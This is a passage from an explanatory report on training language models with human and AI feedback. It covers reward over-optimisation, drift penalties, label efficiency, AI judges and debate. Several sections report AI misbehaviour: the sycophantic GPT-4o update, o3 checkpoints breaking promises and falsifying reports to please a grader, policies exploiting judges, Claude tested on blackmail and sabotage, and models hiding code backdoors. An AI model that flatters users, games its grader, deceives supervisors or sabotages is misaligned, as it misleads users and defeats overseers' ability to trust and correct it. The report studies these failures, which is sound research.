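M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula comes from a mathematical model, and the effect of M was then tested with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model as the judge. Curves based on √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score with noise-free labels, and about 95% or 96% with noisy labels.

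Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labelling cost by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. By this formula alone, doubling the improvement gained with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the proportions vary, but the gains clearly slow down. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human labels, where each doubling of the data made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

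The formula also indicates that a developer should stop moving the policy once K reaches roughly log M, because moving further brings no extra improvement and risks over-optimisation. Buying more labels therefore allows only slightly more movement.

These results assume that someone chooses the pairs to label before learning anything about which outputs are good. Online training has an advantage here, because people judge the new outputs that the policy has begun to favour. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. The formula for reinforcement learning becomes:

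R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from fresh labels. Going from one stage to two adds the same amount as going from two to four, so each added stage helps less here as well. Fresh labels reduce the error from unfamiliar outputs but not the random noise in the scores. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test.

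### Penalising drift from the starting model

Developers usually restrain a policy by charging it for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this *drift penalty*, or KL penalty, as typical of RLHF. The version that Stiennon and colleagues used changes the reward for an output y to:

reward = reward model's score − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy produces the output y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model would have produced it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with λ at 0.05, the value they used in their main runs, the penalty is 0.15. The change increases the reward after the penalty only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.15.

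Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from repeating one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model learned from. The garbled summaries came from a policy they had allowed to drift very far.

The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. A strong penalty can therefore stop the policy from learning what the developer wants. In one experiment on automatically scored tasks, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% and cancelled a reduction in cheating that training had otherwise produced.

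The penalty may do no more than stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not they applied a penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, where they could have stopped training without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure with an AI judge in place of a reward model. The policy learned to exploit the judge at all four penalty strengths tested, judging by a stronger model's ratings of the same outputs.

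Some developers have changed the drift penalty or dropped it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the starting model with the current policy worked better than using a weaker penalty from the beginning. This lets the policy move further from the original model while staying near outputs that recently scored well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs use no drift penalty, including one with rule-based rewards. It describes the penalty as a last resort, since a policy that stays close to its starting point is still learning from a faulty reward.

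### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with a faulty mix of rewards. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

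OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed its use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

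The thumbs ratings are human judgements that cost OpenAI almost nothing. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something has gone wrong. But people can press thumbs-up because a reply agrees with them, without considering whether the advice is good. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

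The update then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on the standard test sets, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of OpenAI's written guidelines for its models.

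Some experienced staff who talked to the model before its release said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and had not been asked to look for sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. The team had set up a channel to discuss the problem. Meanwhile, people in the A/B test had preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it each day.

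OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

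Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the earlier version OpenAI restored. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

Cheap feedback failed here in a case that people could judge. A few experts who spent time with the model found a fault that a much larger number of quick ratings had helped to create. The company had paid for the experts' careful judgements and received them in time, but gave them too little weight.

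### Models that learn what their grader rewards

The summarising policy and the GPT-4o update both drifted towards whatever scored well. A model could also learn that something is grading it, work out what the grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, where the grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

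Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developer wants whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To distinguish the two, researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was giving more weight to the grader than to its developer.

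They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could complete its work only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
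|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Its rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the largest change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

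Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions of the model sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than just better at absorbing documents.

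The evidence comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers tested unfinished versions, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used.

If the trend is general, collecting more judgements may not solve the problem. Developers normally correct a reward model by adding examples where its scores differ from what people want. But a policy that accurately predicts the improved reward model's scores will still earn full reward, so training will not favour a policy that does what the developer intended. The two policies would behave differently only where the reward model was absent or wrong.

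## How few human judgements can training manage with?

Ordinary labels bring smaller improvements as a developer buys more of them, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. A developer can ask people about the outputs whose labels would be most informative, keep collecting judgements on the policy's latest outputs, or ask for a written critique instead of a choice between two answers. Some experiments have matched ordinary training with a tenth of the labels, while others have found no saving.

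### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training a version of Google's Gemma language model with nine billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). It used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, the model being trained produced two answers and received one label indicating the better one.

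| Algorithm | Source of the answers | When the models change | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Most informative pair from 16 answers |

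Periodic RLHF retrains the reward model and policy from scratch each time, so more frequent updates require more computing. Online RLHF avoids this by making small adjustments to the existing models. Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every answer's training signal. Before the nudge, the signal is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer beats the alternative, minus one half. An answer with a 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and becomes more likely, while one with a 30% chance gets −0.2 and becomes less likely.

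Information-directed exploration also requires an estimate of what the reward model has not yet learned. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicts which answer a person would choose. From all possible pairs of the 16 answers, the system requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

Suppose three of the networks estimate the probability that a person prefers answer A at 10%, 50% and 90%. A label would help to show which estimate is closest to the truth. If all three estimates are 50%, the networks predict that people are evenly split, and another label would provide little information. One prompt in the experiment was to classify a comment about getting water from food as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive"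 and "Neutral."

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier methods of choosing informative pairs cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts.

They also projected that one million labels would eventually do the work of one billion, a thousandfold saving. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted the following curve to each algorithm's results and extended it:

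win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels. That far beyond the data, a small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the estimated saving.

The labels came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. It also measured success, by estimating how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The results therefore show how efficiently Gemma learned the simulator's preferences. Real people get tired and misread answers, and their choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula that both the simulator and the learner used.

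Relying on people would also slow the training. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If 64 people worked at once, this would add 26 hours to the training at five minutes per judgement, or 13 days at an hour per judgement.

### Why fresh judgements help

Developers can also collect new labels less often. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes updating reward models and policies weekly with fresh human feedback.

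Researchers still disagree about why online training does better. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) discusses experiments by Tang and others in which online and offline training both led to over-optimisation, but offline training performed worse. Neither the range nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap. The paper proposes that the usual method of limiting how far a policy drifts works poorly when all the training data comes from an older policy.

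### Which outputs should people judge?

*Active learning* means choosing what to label according to what a model has yet to learn. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the best pairs to label are those where the two answers score similarly and the winner is still uncertain. If a reward model estimates that answer A scores between 1 and 5 points more than answer B, A wins anywhere in that range. If the estimated difference is between −0.5 and 0.5, the range is narrower but either answer could win, so a label is more useful. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets and artificial data.

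Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had more success with the opposite approach, favouring pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality. They gathered answers from 30 language models, used an AI judge to label pairs and compared nine ways of selecting the pairs, including their new methods. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the new methods produced better models than training on 60,000 random ones. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the average score on four tests by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs and 12.7 for one of the new methods.

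The two approaches may suit different kinds of training. Melikidze and colleagues trained their policies directly on the labelled pairs, so it helped for each pair to contrast a clearly good answer with a bad one. DeepMind used the labels to train a reward model, which then scored many other answers for the policy to learn from, so it made sense to collect labels where the reward model was unsure. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Melikidze and colleagues found that uncertain pairs were no worse than random ones for training reward models.

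Random selection can also be good enough. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to seven billion parameters online. Their active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current policy's answers are already informative, which leaves little to gain from choosing among them. They tested only one active method.

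Active selection sometimes prevented a training run from going badly wrong. When Oh and colleagues trained the small Gemma-2B model to be harmless, some of the runs with randomly selected pairs badly damaged its general abilities. With one of the AI judges, accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection and did not fall with active selection. The difference was much smaller for stronger models.

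The 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games also had mixed results from asking people about uncertain outputs, so a developer cannot assume that this method will reduce the number of labels needed.

### Asking experts to explain their judgements

Written feedback can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a choice between two answers can't. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) reports that training on written feedback matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

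Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, applied this idea to the situation Shlegeris described, in which experts can judge an output well but have time for only a few. Their basic method repeats four steps:

1. The policy trains on scores from a *proxy*, a cheaper model that stands in for the expert.
2. The expert regularly scores a small sample of new outputs, and training stops if these scores fall, which is a sign of over-optimisation.
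3. The expert writes critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. The researchers use the critiques to improve the proxy, and training resumes.

The researchers improved the proxy by rewriting its instructions or by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on the critiques). The fine-tuned proxies were harder to exploit, so the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

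They tested the method on two tasks that a program cannot easily score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Stronger AI models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. Each proxy started as a copy of the model it was scoring.

For comparison, the researchers trained both policies directly on the expert's scores. This raised story quality by 39 points out of 100 and plan quality by 18. The table shows how much of that improvement the cheaper methods achieved.

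| Model and method | Share of the improvement | Reduction in expert reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, rewritten instructions | Up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 3-fold |
| Haiku 4.5, rewritten instructions | About 35% | 30-fold |
| Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned | 100% | 10-fold |

Without updates, the proxies had achieved 8% of the improvement for Qwen and 39% for Haiku, so rewriting the instructions made no difference for Haiku.

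The 50-fold reduction corresponds to about 3,000 reviews, so direct training took roughly 150,000. If each review took a human expert an hour, 150,000 reviews would take 75 person-years. A 20-fold reduction would cut this to less than four person-years, which a developer could afford for an important task.

The best results depended on the expert's written critiques. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for Qwen on the expert's numerical scores alone, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update, even though the proxy had learned from as many reviews as the most heavily trained version. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores.

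The researchers also restarted Qwen's training from the beginning with proxies saved at different stages. Training with the later proxies achieved the full improvement, but training with the earliest, which had learned only from critiques of the starting model's stories, did not.

Choosing informative samples for rewriting the proxy's instructions did not make the proxy agree with the expert more closely than choosing samples at random. The researchers tried using the outputs on which the proxy's scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Two sets of instructions written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did.

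These results come from two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. The experiments also used an AI in place of a human expert. Because Haiku and this expert, Opus, were both Claude models, the proxy may have learned the expert's standards more easily than it would a person's. Human experts might also write shorter or less consistent critiques than Opus does.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

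A developer with a fixed budget must decide how careful each judgement should be. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose compared accurate labels, at a notional $1 each, with less reliable ones from a small language model, at $0.10 each. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and the accurate ones second, then tested it on questions with two possible answers.

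The best mix of cheap and accurate labels depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the money would not buy enough accurate ones to teach the task. At $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. The cheap labels gave the model a rough grasp of the task, and the accurate ones corrected it. From $1,024, the developer could afford enough accurate labels to do without the cheap ones. Asking for accurate labels on the questions the model was least sure about helped only near the bottom of the middle range of budgets, where it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

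Larger models needed fewer labels. On one set of exam questions, 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3's eight-billion-parameter version, but 256 were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the fewest OpenAI's training service allowed. It could probably answer most of the questions already and needed the labels only to identify the task. As models become more capable, it may therefore make sense to buy fewer, better labels. But a yes-or-no question is far simpler than a long piece of work by an AI agent, so the results may not carry over.

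Later research has looked for ways to get more from a small number of good labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 true labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe then labelled the remaining data. Training on the probe's labels worked about as well as training on two to five times as many true labels (1,000 to 2,500).

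*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) examined longer texts, with unreliable supervision from AI models or people short of time. With this supervision, improving the training data mattered more than training on preferences between outputs.

### Correcting an AI's labels

AI labels can be hundreds of times cheaper than human ones. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the cost of one preference judgement at $0.67 from a human and $0.0011 from GPT-4o. A developer can have an AI label everything and pay people to correct its mistakes, if there is a way to find them.

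*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find mistakes in AI labels. GPT-4o first labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. The reward model learned the patterns behind most of the labels, so a label that contradicted those patterns was probably wrong. The system automatically reversed the labels that contradicted the patterns most strongly and sent less clear cases to people. It then trained a new reward model on the human corrections and the most reliable AI labels, and repeated the process.

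The researchers tested this on a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers and another about summaries of Reddit posts. People needed to label only 6% of the first and 7% of the second. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on the first dataset and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the second, close to the accuracy reached when people labelled everything. On the first dataset, each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen example. Policies trained on the corrected data did slightly better than those trained on all the human labels, according to an AI judge.

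The human corrections came from the existing datasets, but Xu and colleagues had changed many of these labels. They believed the datasets contained many mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed those that differed from its predictions, which were 25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second. They treated the altered labels as correct. Models trained on them did perform better, which suggests that many of the changes were right. But the changes also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which may have favoured a method that relies on a reward model.

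The method could also miss a mistake that the AI makes consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred confident answers to accurate ones, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the wrong labels would look reliable. The researchers propose having people check a few of the labels that look most reliable, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a related method with new human annotators. The annotators checked a small set of pairs with help from search engines and AI assistants, and the researchers used this set to find the reward model's weaknesses. The researchers then looked for similar pairs in a larger collection and had AI models label them, using human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs, which they expanded to 26 million without further human work. An eight-billion-parameter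 reward model trained on this data outperformed every existing open reward model on seven standard tests.

### Rare failures

Researchers measure these savings by average quality, such as a win rate, a mean score or the share of judgements a reward model predicts correctly. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files once per million outputs. Eliminating this failure would raise its win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, far too little to detect with the 1,000 prompts in DeepMind's test. A policy trained on 20,000 labels could match the win rate of one trained on 200,000 and still delete files much more often.

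An average can hide common problems too. Oh and colleagues trained policies on a weak reward model, and some of them had win rates above 90% even though their accuracy on general tests had dropped by more than ten percentage points.

Active learning could in principle direct people towards rare failures, but only if the policy produces one during training and the reward model's score for it is uncertain. If the reward model gives the failure a high score with little uncertainty, the system has no basis for selecting it for human review.

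People would also need time to find the failures before they could label them, as in the Pong experiment. If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, finding even 12 examples would mean searching about 12 million.

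## Can AI judges stand in for people?

An AI judge can assess outputs much faster and more cheaply than a person. To train a model with AI feedback, a developer writes down what good behaviour looks like, and another model judges each output against that description. The description may be a list of general principles (often called a *constitution*) or a set of criteria for one kind of task (a *rubric*). The judge's verdicts become the reward, either directly or through a reward model trained on them.

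### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used about ten written principles, instead of human labels of harmful outputs, to train a chatbot to avoid harm. They started with an RLHF model trained only to be helpful, so it readily answered harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. When one prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. In its critique, it noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised answer advised against it. The model revised its answers over several rounds, and the researchers then trained it to give the final versions straight away.

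In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose the one that better satisfied a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human labels of harm.

The written principles also helped correct a fault that human labels had caused. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model learned to dodge controversial questions. To fix this with RLHF, a developer would have to write new instructions and collect new labels, typically tens of thousands. With AI feedback, the developer can change the principles and run the judge again. The judge can also label outputs from each new version of the model, so the developer depends less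 on labels collected earlier.

### How close are AI labels to human ones?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels in otherwise identical training, which Bai and colleagues had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The largest version of the company's PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model and then a policy based on the smallest version. They trained other policies on human labels and asked people to evaluate the results.

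| Human evaluation | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference when they compared the two kinds of policy directly. Both kinds wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which raised their win rates. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 61% and 59%.

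Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with an AI, at GPT-4's prices, and $0.67 with a person. At these rates, one label for each of the 5.3 million outputs in R1-Zero's training would cost about $320,000 from an AI and $3.6 million from people. The real costs would be higher because those outputs were much longer than the summaries. These figures also leave out the cost of training human labellers and setting up the AI judge.

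Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy by how often it picks the same answer from a pair as a human labeller. On summaries, the best judge agreed with the labeller on 78% of pairs. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset, but that figure covers the whole dataset, while the researchers tested the judge only on pairs where the labeller had been confident. The judge's test was therefore probably easier, so its higher score may not mean it is as good as another person. Its best scores on helpfulness and harmlessness were 69% and 72%.

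Agreement also depended on the judge's size, falling from 78% with the largest PaLM 2 to 63% with the smallest. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the smallest judge chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, so it was often responding to the order instead of the content. Even the largest did this 18% of the time. The researchers reduced the problem by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

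Small improvements in an AI judge can lead to a better policy. Giving the judge a rubric that covered coherence, accuracy and coverage, and having it reason before answering, raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the policy trained with the original judge 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on the improved judge's labels matched human choices less often than the other reward model, 74.2% of the time compared with 77.9%, so a developer who looked only at the reward models' accuracy would have picked the worse policy.

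### What human work remains?

Anthropic now also uses AI to write and correct training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude writes the dilemma and a first answer, then rewrites the answer after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these conversations and tested it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. When they left out the rewriting step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 times higher, at 19%.

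People still make some of the judgements. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes training intended to align the model with its constitution. Anthropic also uses crowdworkers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less specific. It attributes better alignment to changes that include "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, models or ordinary programs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the training data included material from human trainers and researchers.

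People also have to write the principles that an AI judge applies. Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group of people should refine them. A badly worded principle can do more damage than a careless label because it can affect millions of verdicts.

Checking the judge requires human verdicts too. Bai and colleagues first used 221 pairs of answers that people had ranked. Models soon chose the better answer more than 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each task. With 3,000 pairs, an agreement rate of 78% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. At $0.67 per label, this check costs about $2,000, however many outputs the judge goes on to label. The developer must repeat it with new human labels as the policy changes.

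When an AI judge and a person disagree, someone has to decide whether the judge, the person or the rule is wrong. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies exposed a problem with what Anthropic had asked for, and an AI judge that copied their judgements more accurately would have preserved that problem. In areas such as medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of trained human experts as the standard.

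### When the judge and the policy make the same mistake

A policy can earn a high reward for a wrong answer if the judge has the same misconception. Suppose 10 of a policy's 100 answers are wrong. If the judge misses two of these, it flags eight and rewards two. If the judge shares most of the policy's misconceptions and misses eight, it flags only two and rewards eight. The policy looks better in the second case because the judge reports fewer mistakes, and further training makes the undetected mistakes more common.

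Asking the same judge again may not help. Lee and colleagues had their judge reason about each pair 16 times and averaged the verdicts, but agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%. They suspect that the randomness needed to vary the reasoning also made the reasoning worse. Averaging can remove occasional errors, but not those the judge makes on every attempt.

While trying to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, Kutasov and colleagues found evidence that Claude and a model judging it shared a mistake. They collected about 10,000 transcripts from Claude in situations like the blackmail test. A judge told specifically to look for the harmful action removed the bad examples, and training on the rest cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's usual reward model worked even less well. The researchers believe this was because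 the reward model was "similar to Claude itself" and had a poor sense of what Claude should do in such situations. They did not measure how often the two models made mistakes on the same transcripts, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Different models can also miss the same fault. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), language models hid malicious behaviour, known as a backdoor, in short programs, and other models looked for it. Only three of the judging models found one particular backdoor, written by an OpenAI model. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually successful, so it does not show how common such shared failures are.

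A judge can improve a policy's average performance even if it has the same weaknesses as the policy. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. After training, people preferred the policy's helpful replies to the starting model's 66% of the time. A model can often recognise a better answer than it would usually write, but this does not protect it from mistakes it fails to recognise.

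### Using debate to find the step that needs checking

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 to help people judge work that is too long or difficult to check directly. One AI defends an answer, another argues against it, and a person decides which is right. If the second AI can find the crucial mistake, the person does not have to read everything else.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large code change. A challenger claims that one function returns the wrong value. The AI cites the documentation of a software library, and the challenger replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can settle the argument by checking the version number.

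Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the work. In the simplest version, where human judgements are consistent, the debate has three steps:

1. The writer carries out the task and records every step.
2. The challenger predicts how a person would judge each step, then either accepts the work or points to a mistake.
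3. If there is a challenge, a person judges only the disputed step. The challenger wins if the step is wrong, and the writer wins if it is right.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and a lawyer needs five minutes to check each one. Checking the whole contract would take about 83 hours, but judging one disputed clause would take five minutes. For 10,000 contracts, the total would fall from about 833,000 hours (417 person-years) to 833 hours. If a contract contains several mistakes, the challenger needs to find only one to win, so the writer has a reason to avoid them all.

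The developer uses human judgements only while training the two models. Once the models are in use, the system accepts the writer's work unless the challenger finds a flaw.

The theorem assumes that a person could verify the work by reading all of it, so it applies to tasks that are too expensive to check, not tasks that people cannot judge. It also assumes that both models can accurately predict human judgements. If they share a false belief about what a person would accept, the challenger may ignore a bad step. Challenging a bad step would not help if people would approve it anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgements are systematically wrong on some questions.

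### How many judgements does a debate need?

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed debates in which a human judge answers yes only with some probability. In one example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study for a clear methodological flaw and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If the challenger disputes the prediction, several people judge the study, and the reviewing AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

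The number of judgements in this version depends on a quantity K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in individual judgements. If K is 1, changing the probability of a yes by up to one percentage point on every question changes the probability of the final answer by at most one percentage point. The published procedure collects this many judgements on the disputed step:

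192 × (150K)² × log 100

With K equal to 1, this comes to about 20 million judgements. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The result is important because the number of judgements does not grow with the length of the work, but 20 million would be far too expensive for an ordinary dispute.

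Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, instead counted how many bits (zeros or ones) a judge must read. They considered a computation made of simple logical operations called gates. One debater writes down the result of every gate, and the other points to a gate with a mistake. A judge can settle the debate by reading at most:

log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits

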